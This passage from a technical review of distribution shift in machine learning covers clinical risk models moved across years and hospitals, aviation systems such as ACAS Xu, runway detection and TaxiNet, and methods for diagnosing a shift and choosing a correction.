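Guo and colleagues then trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. They treated each period as an environment and compared standard training with IRM, three feature-matching methods (CORAL, MMD and adversarial feature matching), and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the period with the most errors. They also tested a version of each matching method that used up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. Some models did significantly better than standard training and others significantly worse, but no model's AUC differed from that of standard training by more than 0.050. Adding more unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference.

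The table shows what the sepsis results would mean for 100 patients admitted in the test period, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Test period | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial adaptation to 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
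| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Training on newer data made a larger difference than adaptation. The model trained on 2008–2016 also had about three times as many patients to learn from as the one trained on 2008–2010, so the improvement isn't due only to newer data. But models trained only on labels from 2017–2019 generally did better on the test period than those trained on 2008–2016, by up to 0.071 in AUC, even though they had less than half as many patients. The exceptions were in predicting death and ventilation, two of the four tasks.

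Guo and colleagues' tuning procedure usually chose settings so weak that the corrections were close to standard training, and stronger settings didn't help. They suggest a theoretical explanation, which is that feature matching can fail when the outcome's frequency or its relation to the inputs changes, as in the bound by Zhao and colleagues described earlier. They conclude that it is hard to make a model robust by looking for stable patterns without knowing what kind of shift to expect.

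### What local labels can do

A hospital that adopts another hospital's model can use it unmodified, change the alert threshold, or fine-tune the model on its own patients. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared these options at four English hospital trusts for detecting COVID-19 from the routine records of emergency admissions. They trained a small neural network at each trust and tested it at the other three, aiming to catch 85% of infected patients. No trust had access to another's data, or even to the averages needed to put the inputs on the same scale.

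| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Infected patients caught** | | | | |
| Unmodified | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| New threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| **AUC** | | | | |
| Unmodified or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| Trained from scratch on local data | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

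At Portsmouth, a new threshold found 12 more of every 100 infected patients, and fine-tuning found 13 more. Changing the threshold doesn't change how patients are ranked, so finding more infected patients this way usually means more false alarms. Fine-tuning improved the ranking, closing 58% of the gap in AUC at Oxford, 61% at Portsmouth and 30% at Birmingham.

At Bedfordshire, the fine-tuned models did better than one trained from scratch on local data. The trust had only 1,177 patients, compared with more than 10,000 at each of the others, so it had the most to gain from a model first trained elsewhere. Its results are also the least certain, and the difference could be due to chance. Pooling data from several trusts did not work as well as local tuning. At three of the four trusts, a pooled model ranked patients less well than the unmodified models did, and at Birmingham it did about the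 same.

Some models need little correction. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* describes one that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. Its AUC was 0.81 at the Dutch hospital where its developers trained it, and 0.80, 0.76 and 0.75 at three others, one in the United States. Its probabilities also remained fairly accurate. One possible reason is that a laboratory result depends less on local coding habits than a sepsis diagnosis does, although doctors still choose whom to test.

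### Recalibrate, refit or retrain?

A hospital with local outcomes must also decide how much of the model to change. Platt scaling, the recalibration method mentioned earlier, replaces each patient's log-odds of the outcome, z, with

a + bz,

and estimates only a and b from local data. Refitting estimates every coefficient again. It can correct more kinds of error but needs more patients.

In the lactate example, suppose the model is a regression that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of any patient who has had the test. At a hospital that tests everyone, the model adds this amount for every patient, and recalibration can remove it with a suitable value of *a*. At a hospital that routinely tests all surgical patients, the model wrongly ranks them above other patients. Recalibration preserves that ranking, so the hospital must refit the model or remove the predictor.

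Hospitals also have to decide when to update their models. In 2019, Davis and colleagues published a method for updating clinical models that have drifted, and in 2020 they published one for detecting drift in calibration. Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied transfer learning and drift-triggered retraining at hospitals in Toronto. Guo and colleagues note that such maintenance generally depends on someone noticing that a model has got worse or knowing why the data changed. The longer outcomes take to become known, the later anyone can notice the decline.

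Retraining can also teach the new version of a model to predict the old version's alerts, a risk the Epic study illustrates. This can happen when alerts influence which patients get cultures and antibiotics, because those decisions affect the labels for the next round of training. A hospital can reduce this risk by having doctors review a sample of patients, including some the model did not flag.

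### Models pretrained on patient records

Developers pretrain foundation models for patient records on many unlabelled records, for instance by having them predict later entries from earlier ones. Pretraining could help when coding changes, because a model may learn that an old code and a new one appear in similar circumstances.

After their negative results, Guo and colleagues tested pretrained models in 2023 and concluded in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* that pretraining makes predictions more robust over time. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites this work as evidence that pretrained models are more robust to changes over time. Moving a model to another hospital is a separate problem, because codes and testing habits may differ more between hospitals than within one hospital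 from year to year. Pretraining can also preserve traces of the hospital the data came from, as the pathology models showed, so a pretrained model still needs testing on local patients.

### Similar data, different remedies

Butler and colleagues argue that P(Y|X) can change for at least three reasons, which look alike in the data but each need a different remedy. The reasons are a changed mechanism, a hidden factor that affects both inputs and outcome, and a change in which patients enter the data.

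Their example of a changed mechanism is a hypothetical model that predicts severe dementia within two years. One of its inputs is whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. At a clinic that prescribes the drug only in advanced cases, patients who take it are probably close to severe dementia. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. They prefer to leave the prescription out of the model and rely on a biological marker of the disease. If the team has data from the new clinic in advance, it can instead adjust for the difference in prescribing.

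If the cause is a hidden factor, such as poverty in the earlier heart disease example, removing one input may not help, because the factor can affect many inputs. The team needs to record the factor or a good substitute, or else recalibrate or refit the model on local outcomes.

Selection can create a relation that doesn't exist in the population. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts readmission for heart failure using severe asthma as an input. Suppose that, among 10,000 people, severe heart failure and severe asthma each affect 10% and are unrelated. A specialist hospital admits everyone with either condition and one in nine of the rest.

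| | Severe asthma | No severe asthma |
|---|---|---|
| People with severe heart failure, all admitted | 100 | 900 |
| Other people | 900 | 8,100 |
| Others admitted | 900 | 900 |
| Share of admitted patients with severe heart failure | 10% | 50% |

Among admitted patients, asthma seems to protect against heart failure, but only because most patients without asthma needed some other serious reason to be admitted. At a community hospital that admits one in three people with neither condition, 25% of the patients without asthma would have heart failure, rather than 50%.

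The remedy is to weight each patient by one divided by the chance of admission. Patients with neither condition then count nine times, both percentages become 10%, and the false relation disappears. These weights make the data match the whole population, but the community hospital also selects its patients, so matching that hospital would require a weight of three instead of nine. Either calculation requires information about people the specialist hospital did not admit, which its own records lack.

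To find the right remedy, Butler and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Define the outcome, the inputs and the places where the model will be used.
2. Draw a diagram of what causes what, and mark the parts that may change between places.
3. Check whether enough stable inputs remain, and whether the budget, computing power and privacy rules allow the model to be updated.
4. Choose a correction and compare it with the alternatives.

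They acknowledge that such diagrams are often incomplete or wrong, and that some changes, such as those in professional norms or in how a hospital organises its work, may be impossible to draw.

Their article reports no experiment, only worked examples, so it offers no evidence that teams who follow the four steps choose better corrections. Other studies are relevant to its advice to avoid inputs whose relation to the outcome changes. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, withholding the patient's sex helped much more than any domain generalisation method. But the researchers had created that mismatch themselves and knew which input was misleading.

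Jeanselme and colleagues kept the pattern of testing, which many teams discard because it varies between hospitals. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care on patients admitted on weekdays, then applied them to patients admitted at weekends, when testing habits differ. Their network predicts which of 21 laboratory tests doctors will order, and when, as well as the patient's survival. They report that it was more accurate than models that ignored the testing pattern, and that it transferred better to weekend patients. Butler and colleagues accept that an unstable input can be worth keeping if the shift is weak, and suggest testing how sensitive the model is to it. The change from weekdays to weekends at the same hospital is a fairly mild shift, so a testing pattern that helps there could still make a model less accurate in another country.

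## What has worked in aviation?

Aviation authorities can decide in advance much of what an aircraft will encounter, whereas hospitals can't choose their patients and carmakers have little control over the streets their customers use. Runways, for example, carry standard markings, and aircraft approach them within a narrow range of angles. Developers therefore tend to deal with mismatch by stating the conditions of use precisely and showing that their data covers them, rather than by adapting a model to new conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

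The approval process favours this approach too. The National Academies note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually gets involved early in a safety system's development, while the American road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. Evidence about a fixed model also stops applying once the model adapts. And there is little data to adapt to, because flights to collect images may be heavily regulated and are dangerous outside ordinary conditions (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*).

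The public evidence is limited. The table shows where the results for four widely studied tasks come from. None of these results comes from a system in regular service.

| Task | What the model receives | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other aircraft | Seven numbers | Mathematical proofs about prototypes |
| Finding the runway | One image | Synthetic images and some recorded real ones |
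| Taxiing by camera | A stream of images | A flight simulator |
| Predicting engine life | Sensor readings from each flight | Simulated engines |

Companies have done more than this in private. Daedalean published reports with the FAA and EASA on runway detection, but according to *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), it disclosed neither its networks nor its training data.

### Collision avoidance: checking the whole input range

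ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or indicates that no turn is needed. The original design looks up this advice in more than two gigabytes of tables, which is too large for older aircraft electronics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement, a set of 45 small neural networks that approximate the tables in about three megabytes.

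*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the system's seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of 45 networks to use, one for each combination of nine time values and five kinds of advice, so each network receives only the other five inputs.

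Distribution mismatch is a much smaller problem here than for a camera-based system. The tables supply the right answer across the whole input range, so nobody has to collect examples of rare encounters.

Engineers can check a network over a continuous range of inputs, including the gaps between table entries. Each network has 300 internal units, which pass on a positive signal and output zero otherwise. For each pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can find its highest and lowest values exactly. There are up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90, so verification programs must rule out large groups of them at once. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of the input space. In 125 of them the network never gives any wrong advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain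 kinds of wrong advice.

Proving that each of a network's answers obeys a rule doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. For example, a network could always advise a turn when another aircraft is close ahead, but alternate between left and right, so that the aircraft flies more or less straight on. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research had covered only single answers. They started from collisions and worked backwards to find earlier positions that could lead to them if the aircraft followed the advice. To keep the number of positions manageable, they rounded the values that describe the encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight, and found that the networks were unsafe even under these favourable assumptions.

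The same kind of analysis can also show that a system meets a safety requirement. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. Such a proof covers only one set of networks, so a team that retrains them has to repeat it.

Some mismatch also arises outside the network. If a sensor measures the distance incorrectly, the network gives advice that suits the measured distance rather than the actual one. If other aircraft manoeuvre more sharply than the tables' designers assumed, the advice in the tables is wrong. Checking every input deals with covariate shift but not with this kind of concept shift.

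### Runway detection: synthetic training, real landings

Detecting the runway in camera images could help pilots land, or one day help aircraft land themselves. Ducoffe and colleagues built LARD, a public dataset for this task, around an explicit operational design domain. The domain limits six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation: its distance from the runway, the vertical and sideways angles of its path, and its pitch, roll and yaw. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a path that slopes down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The domain also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway.

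The training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. Someone marks the four corners of each runway on a map once, and their positions in an image can then be calculated for any viewpoint. The first release also included 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. By 2025, Chigot and colleagues were reporting 1,800 real images.

*YOLO-RWY* (2024) reports how well detectors trained only on the synthetic images performed on both kinds of image. The scores are average precision, the measure used for lidar detectors, averaged here over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The difficult images are LARD's "edge cases", which include bad weather and poor light.

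| Detector | Synthetic | Ordinary real | Difficult real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (YOLOv8) | 75.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| Standard network with augmentation | 74.9 | 60.0 | 38.1 |
| YOLO-RWY (modified network with augmentation) | 76.0 | 61.1 | 41.3 |
| YOLO-RWY, given images at twice the width and height | 78.5 | 74.4 | 51.7 |
| YOLO-RWY, fine-tuned on the ordinary real images | | | 57.9 |

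The standard network lost 17 points on ordinary real images and 41 on difficult ones. Augmentation, which varied colour, shape, blur, weather and image quality, slightly lowered the score on synthetic images but raised both scores on real images. A team that tested only on synthetic images would have rejected augmentation and accepted several changes to the network's design that raised or maintained the synthetic-image score but lowered the real-image scores.

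Using larger images helped more than augmentation and needed no retraining. It narrowed the gap between synthetic and ordinary real images from 15 points to four. Much of that gap may have come from lost detail rather than the artificial look of the training data. Some of the real frames are 3,840 pixels wide, compared with 2,448 for the synthetic ones, so shrinking both to 640 pixels removes more detail from the real ones.

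Fine-tuning on ordinary real images raised the score on difficult ones by almost 17 points, although the new images did not show the hardest conditions. LARD's stated domain excludes bad weather and darkness. A manufacturer could respond to the low scores by forbidding use of the system in those conditions, though this would make it less useful. Many airports already have ground equipment that can guide an automatic landing in bad weather, so the camera doesn't have to cover every case.

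### Landing at night

Chigot and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, studied extending the domain to night landings without any real night images for training. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and used a flight simulator, X-Plane 12, to make 10,000 synthetic images, half of them at night, from 199 airports. They tested on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime real images from eight other airports.

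| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Adding the synthetic images raised the night score by 28 points. Domain adaptation, which pushed the features of real and synthetic runways closer together, then added less than half a point. With 200 test images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. When all the synthetic images showed daytime scenes, adaptation gave a lower daytime score than simple mixing (63.7 versus 65.3). Chigot and colleagues consider adaptation promising, but nearly all the improvement in their experiment came from coverage.

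The researchers gave no night scores for models trained on synthetic daytime images alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 28-point gain came from the night scenes and how much from training on ten times as many airports. Despite this large improvement, the best night score was still 24 points below the best day score, and the detector wasn't ready for use at night.

### How well do simulators stand in for reality?

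*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the dataset, with about 110,000 images from three kinds of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. Detectors trained on all five sources did best on average. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source.

All these tests used synthetic images. Chigot and colleagues found that a detector whose only runway images came from X-Plane did about as well on real daytime runways as one trained on real images. The contrast suggests that a failure to transfer between simulators doesn't reliably predict a failure on real runways, although the studies used different networks and Chigot and colleagues' had already been trained on ordinary photographs. Using several simulators is a sensible precaution, but only tests on real images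 can show whether it worked.

Bougacha and colleagues also compared two runway detectors at the edge of the operational design domain, which sets limits on position and angle. They trained the first to find only runways within those limits, and the second to find runways slightly outside them as well. Of 8,178 runways just outside the limits, the first found 4,632 and the second 7,808. Within the limits, the second scored lower, at 62.7 compared with 69.7, mainly because its extra detections counted as false alarms. On a measure that accepted them, the second scored 69.8 and the first 68.8. Training slightly beyond the limits therefore looks worthwhile if the rest of the system can identify which runway the aircraft should use.

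A team can also define the domain too narrowly. The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. No amount of data from single-runway airports would have prepared a detector to choose between parallel runways.

### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera on the right wing to keep an aircraft on the centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes tests of this requirement in 30-second simulator runs that varied the starting position and the time of day.

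As with the driving policies discussed earlier, each mistake changes the next image the controller receives. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) maps the starting positions from which the simulated aircraft fails. In one case, the aircraft left the runway because of a painted marking. When the researchers covered the marking in the images, the aircraft completed the run. Because the camera was mounted on one wing, it also had a wider view of the runway when the aircraft started left of the centre line. A test that only measures average error on separate images could easily miss such failures.

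Changes in light require a further correction. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a simple one that shifts every image in a similar taxiing system to the same average brightness. If dusk darkens all the pixels equally, this restores the original image exactly. The correction can't remove a shadow across half the taxiway or make a dark runway with lights along it look like a daytime one.

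The system in that study reduces each image to 8 × 16 pixels, partly to make formal verification faster. Even at that size, engineers can't easily define the set of all images the camera might capture on a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead represents the aircraft, camera and network as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability of moving from each one to another. The accuracy of the calculated risk depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which can change with the weather.

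The alternative is to detect the change and stop. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) tests a monitor that checks how well a model can tell recent inputs from earlier ones. The model can only guess if conditions are stable, but it can succeed if they are changing, such as when night is falling. Depending on its design, the monitor raised the alarm in simulated taxiing after an average of 13 to 17 time steps when day turned to night, and 19 to 25 when something knocked the camera askew. It raised no alarms when nothing changed.

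The delay could still be too long. At five metres per second and one image per second, as in the brightness study, the aircraft would travel 65 metres in 13 steps. A heading error of 1.3 degrees would put it about 1.5 metres off course over that distance. A knocked camera made TaxiNet fail consistently, so a slow alarm might come after the failure. The monitor's developers also cannot guarantee an upper limit on the delay, because they do not restrict how conditions might change. Such a monitor suits gradual changes like dusk better than sudden ones.

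### Predicting engine life

Researchers have studied domain adaptation much more in maintenance, where a model predicts how many more flights an engine can make before it fails. Most studies use C-MAPSS, a four-part dataset of simulated engines that run until they fail.

| Part | Engines for training | Operating conditions | Types of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 6 | 1 |
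| FD003 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 6 | 2 |

An operating condition is a combination of altitude, speed and throttle setting. The faults are wear in the high-pressure compressor and, in FD003 and FD004, also in the fan. *Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation* (2019) tested adaptation from each part of the dataset to each of the others, 12 directions in all. Sensor readings were more alike between parts with the same number of operating conditions.

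The direction of transfer matters because the conditions in one part of the dataset can include those in another. *Transfer learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Consensus Self-Organizing Models* (2019) shows that readings from engines under one condition fall within the range of readings under six. When a model moves from FD002, which has six conditions, to FD001, which has one, its training data includes similar labelled readings, so importance weighting could in principle correct the difference. In the opposite direction, the training data has no examples from most of the new conditions, and weighting can't supply them. Domain adaptation can use unlabelled readings from those conditions, but it has to rely on assumptions about what wear looks like in them. FD001 also has no examples of worn fans. Averaging results over all 12 directions would hide these differences.

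If wear raises a temperature reading by 10 degrees and a higher throttle setting raises it by 100, a model trained at one setting could mistake the higher throttle for severe wear. Since the data includes altitude, speed and throttle, a team can subtract the normal reading for each condition. This uses knowledge of the engine and may remove much of the mismatch before any adaptation.

A newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, contains simulated data from complete flights, including the climb and descent. *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction* (2023) uses it to transfer models between engines that make short, medium and long flights. If 40% of the readings from short flights come from the climb, compared with 10% from long ones, matching all the features at once would force at least 30% of the short-flight readings to resemble readings from a different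 phase. The proposed method avoids this by matching features within each phase, just as features can be matched within each class when label frequencies differ. The study covered only the three of six possible transfer directions that its researchers expected to be hardest, so it doesn't show whether the method is also safe when the mismatch is mild.

These results may not carry over to an airline's fleet. *LAMA-Net* (2022) notes that the C-MAPSS data comes from commercial software, not from real engines, and a 2025 review, *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, still used the two simulated datasets to compare methods. Airlines also try to repair engines well before they fail, so their unlabelled readings would come mostly from healthy engines, while the simulated training data includes engines that wear out completely. Label frequencies would then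 differ between the two datasets, and feature matching can make predictions worse when that happens.

### What EASA asks about data

Under EASA's guidance, a learned component needs its own operational design domain, separate from that of the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain also guides how developers select, collect and prepare the data. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) works through this process for runway detection.

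The data must be both complete, covering every part of the domain, and representative, with proportions that resemble those in use. These goals can conflict. The first version of LARD drew its positions mostly from near the middle of each range, while the second drew them evenly across it. If real approaches stay close to the ideal path, the first version is more representative. The second covers the edges better but can waste effort on cases that hardly ever occur.

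Completeness also depends on how finely a team divides the domain. If it splits each of LARD's six position and angle ranges into ten intervals, there are a million combinations, and 14,433 images can cover at most 1.4% of them. Covering every combination of intervals from any two ranges is much easier, because the 15 pairs of ranges give only 1,500 combinations. But a detector could still fail when three values coincide, for example when the aircraft is far away, rolling and off to one side.

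For ACAS Xu, covering the stated ranges means covering every input the networks can receive. For a runway camera, six numbers describe the aircraft's viewpoint, but two images can share all six and still differ in snow, glare or dirt on the lens. Coverage of the domain is therefore much weaker evidence for a camera than for a system with a few numerical inputs, and it is evidence only about the factors that someone thought to list. EASA also advises authorities to ask how an operator will detect changes in the data after deployment.

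Generic ways to measure all this are still under development. By the time of its 2024 concept paper, EASA had set out what applicants should show but had not settled how they could show it. It planned to complete its list of acceptable ways to meet the requirements using results from MLEAP, an EU research project. MLEAP studied methods and tools for checking whether data is complete and representative, and whether a model is robust and generalises to new data. EASA was also following work on an industry standard by a joint group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE.

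### From guidance to rules

EASA's concept papers are not binding. The first, in 2021, covered systems that assist people, and the second, in 2024, added systems that act under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third version that also covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The comment period closed on 12 August.

EASA is developing binding requirements separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA still described the 2025 specifications as a proposal in its account for a conference of regulators in September 2026.

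In the same account, EASA says the amount of evidence should depend on how much people rely on a system. A tool used by an approved organisation may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Suppose an airline uses an engine-life model to decide which engines to inspect first, but still inspects all of them on the normal schedule. An error caused by mismatch then mostly wastes time. If the airline skips inspections because the model predicts a long life, the same error could leave a failing engine in service, so the airline would need much stronger evidence that the model works on its own fleet.

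## How can a team choose a correction for a new application and test it?

Suppose a model has lost accuracy in a new place, and the team has enough labelled cases from there to measure the loss but not enough to train a new model. The team should first find out what has changed. It can then shortlist corrections that suit the change, test them on local cases, and restrict the model's use if none is good enough.

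### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to calculate how much of a loss comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and labels. The relation can only be compared for inputs that occur in both places. If no training patient was over 70, nobody knows how often the model would have been wrong about such patients at the training hospital. The method therefore defines a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both training and deployment:

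S(x) ∝ P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's error rate on inputs of kind x in training and in deployment. The rise in error is then the sum of three parts:

1. **Harder familiar cases:** the average of R_P over S, minus its average over P.
2. **Changed relation:** the average of R_Q − R_P over S.
3. **New or rare cases:** the average of R_Q over Q, minus its average over S.

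In this hypothetical example, the new hospital has older patients and its doctors also define the disease slightly differently.

| Age | Share in training | Share in deployment | Share in S | Error in training | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 50 to 70 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 7% | 9% |
| Over 70 | 0% | 30% | 0% | Unknown | 20% |

The overall error rises from 4.0% to 10.8%. Averaged over S, the error is 4.5% with the training error rates and 6.5% with the deployment error rates. Harder familiar cases therefore account for 0.5 points of the rise, the changed relation for 2.0, and new cases for 4.3. Importance weighting suits harder familiar cases, so it would address only the smallest part of the rise. The team would gain more from labelled examples of patients over 70. To correct for the changed relation, the team would need local labels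 or an additional input that explains the difference.

Real data rarely divides into three groups, so the method trains a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If there are equal numbers of each, every training case is weighted by the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and every deployment case by the probability that it came from training. A training patient under 50 would get a weight of 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3), or a third, and one aged 50 to 70 would get a half. These weights give the two age groups equal total weight, as in S. Deployment patients over 70 get a weight of zero.

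The calculation can be imprecise when there are few labels. With 400 labelled local patients, the 6.5% in the example would have a margin of error of about three points, so the two points attributed to the changed relation could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues tested the method by predicting from census data whether a person had a job. They built a known mismatch into each test.

| Training data | Deployment data | Main cause found | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
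|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education levels | Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61%, 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | New cases | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | Changed inputs, with all ages present in training | Weight the existing data | 69%, 80% |

People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects their chance of having a job. Without an education column, people who looked identical in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. The diagnosis showed that the relation between the inputs and employment had changed, but someone who knew about employment would still have had to guess that education was the missing input.

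The method can also show why a correction failed. Cai and colleagues applied it to the internal features of networks that classify land use in satellite images. The networks were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Adversarial feature matching reduced the loss due to changed features, as intended, but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. The network did no better than one with standard training. This trade-off is a known risk in domain adaptation theory.

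For tabular data, entropic projection alignment, the weighting method described earlier, can help identify which columns changed. Amoukou and colleagues weight the training data to match the deployment data on a few columns at a time, and check how closely everything else then matches. They choose the smallest set of columns that does nearly as well as the best set. This works without deployment labels, but it assumes only a few columns are responsible for the change.

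### Which shifts statistical tests miss

A team with no labels yet can use a statistical test to check whether new inputs differ from the training inputs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly by staff of the online retailer Trendyol, measured what such tests detect. The team repeated experiments from Rabanser and colleagues' *Failing Loudly* on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. One test compared the images pixel by pixel, another random combinations of pixels, and a third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distributions as a whole.

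The tests did poorly on three kinds of shift:

- **Missing classes.** When examples of one class disappeared, MMD detected the change in 27% of trials with 1,000 photographs. The other two tests managed at most 13%.
- **Adversarial changes.** These are tiny alterations that someone designs to make a model fail. MMD detected them in 7% of trials with 1,000 photographs, and the other tests never did.
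- **Changes to a few inputs.** When every image had added noise, the pixel test typically detected it with 50 images. When one image in ten did, it needed 10,000. When one in ten was rotated, moved or enlarged, no test typically noticed at any sample size tried.

No test that uses only inputs can detect a fourth kind of change, one in P(Y|X) alone. Tests that examined inputs and labels together detected all such changes in 20 artificial data streams, but these tests require labels. Using the model's own outputs in place of labels, as Pullu and colleagues suggest, would not help here, because an unchanged model's outputs will have the same distribution as before if its inputs do.

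Tests can also raise too many alarms. Pullu and colleagues added artificial changes to a Trendyol table with 137.5 million rows, and three of their five tests raised an alarm almost everywhere, including where they had changed nothing. Columns that behaved like identification numbers caused this in the pixel-style test. A version of MMD did much better once they set its threshold using unchanged data. It detected 80% of the strongly altered stretches with a 3% false alarm rate, but it was unreliable when fewer than 0.6% of the labels had changed.

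### Why an alarm does not reveal the cause

Out-of-distribution detectors usually give each input a single score for how unfamiliar it is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a score cannot always distinguish one type of shift from another. For example, a car's detector might give a score of 0.9 both to foggy scenes and to scenes with an unknown type of vehicle. If 5% of images score 0.9, the team cannot tell from the scores whether those images show fog, the new vehicle or a mix of the two. The team could address fog with augmentation or a limit on where the car drives, but it would need labelled examples of the new vehicle.

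They found the same problem in their experiments. Detectors for a network trained on CIFAR-10 usually distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but the scores for altered photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits overlapped heavily. Classifiers that used those scores were therefore much worse at identifying the type of image.

Jaziri and colleagues propose replacing the single score with several measurements. Their method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and compares each input with its cleaned-up version at many noise levels. They report that it detects unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the leading detectors and can also classify the type of shift. A team without such a tool has to look at a sample of the flagged cases.

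### Predicting which training method will work

Large comparisons have found no method that performs best on every dataset, so a team with a shortlist may have to try each one. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) tested whether a program could learn to choose instead. The program selects from five methods for handling imbalances between groups, where a group is a combination of a label and another attribute.

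Suppose a team has 1,000 X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A supplied 450 X-rays of sick patients and 50 of healthy ones, and hospital B supplied 50 of sick patients and 450 of healthy ones. A model could label 90% of these X-rays correctly just by identifying the hospital. Each correction method would treat the data differently.

| Method | What it does with the X-rays |
|---|---|
| Standard training | Uses all 1,000 unchanged |
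| Oversampling | Repeats images from the two small groups until all groups are equal |
| Undersampling | Keeps 50 from each group and discards the other 800 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to whichever group has the highest error |
| Logits adjustment | Uses all 1,000 but favours a larger margin for the small groups |

Jiang and Teney built the selector in four steps:

1. Create 720 datasets with different sizes and imbalances by resampling CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one, the task is to tell whether a person's mouth is slightly open, and lipstick is the misleading attribute.
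2. Train a model on each dataset with each of the five methods, and measure its worst-group error, which is the error rate in the group where it does worst.
3. Mark a method as suitable for a dataset if its worst-group error is within five percentage points of the lowest.
4. Train a small neural network to predict which methods are suitable from six measurements of the dataset.

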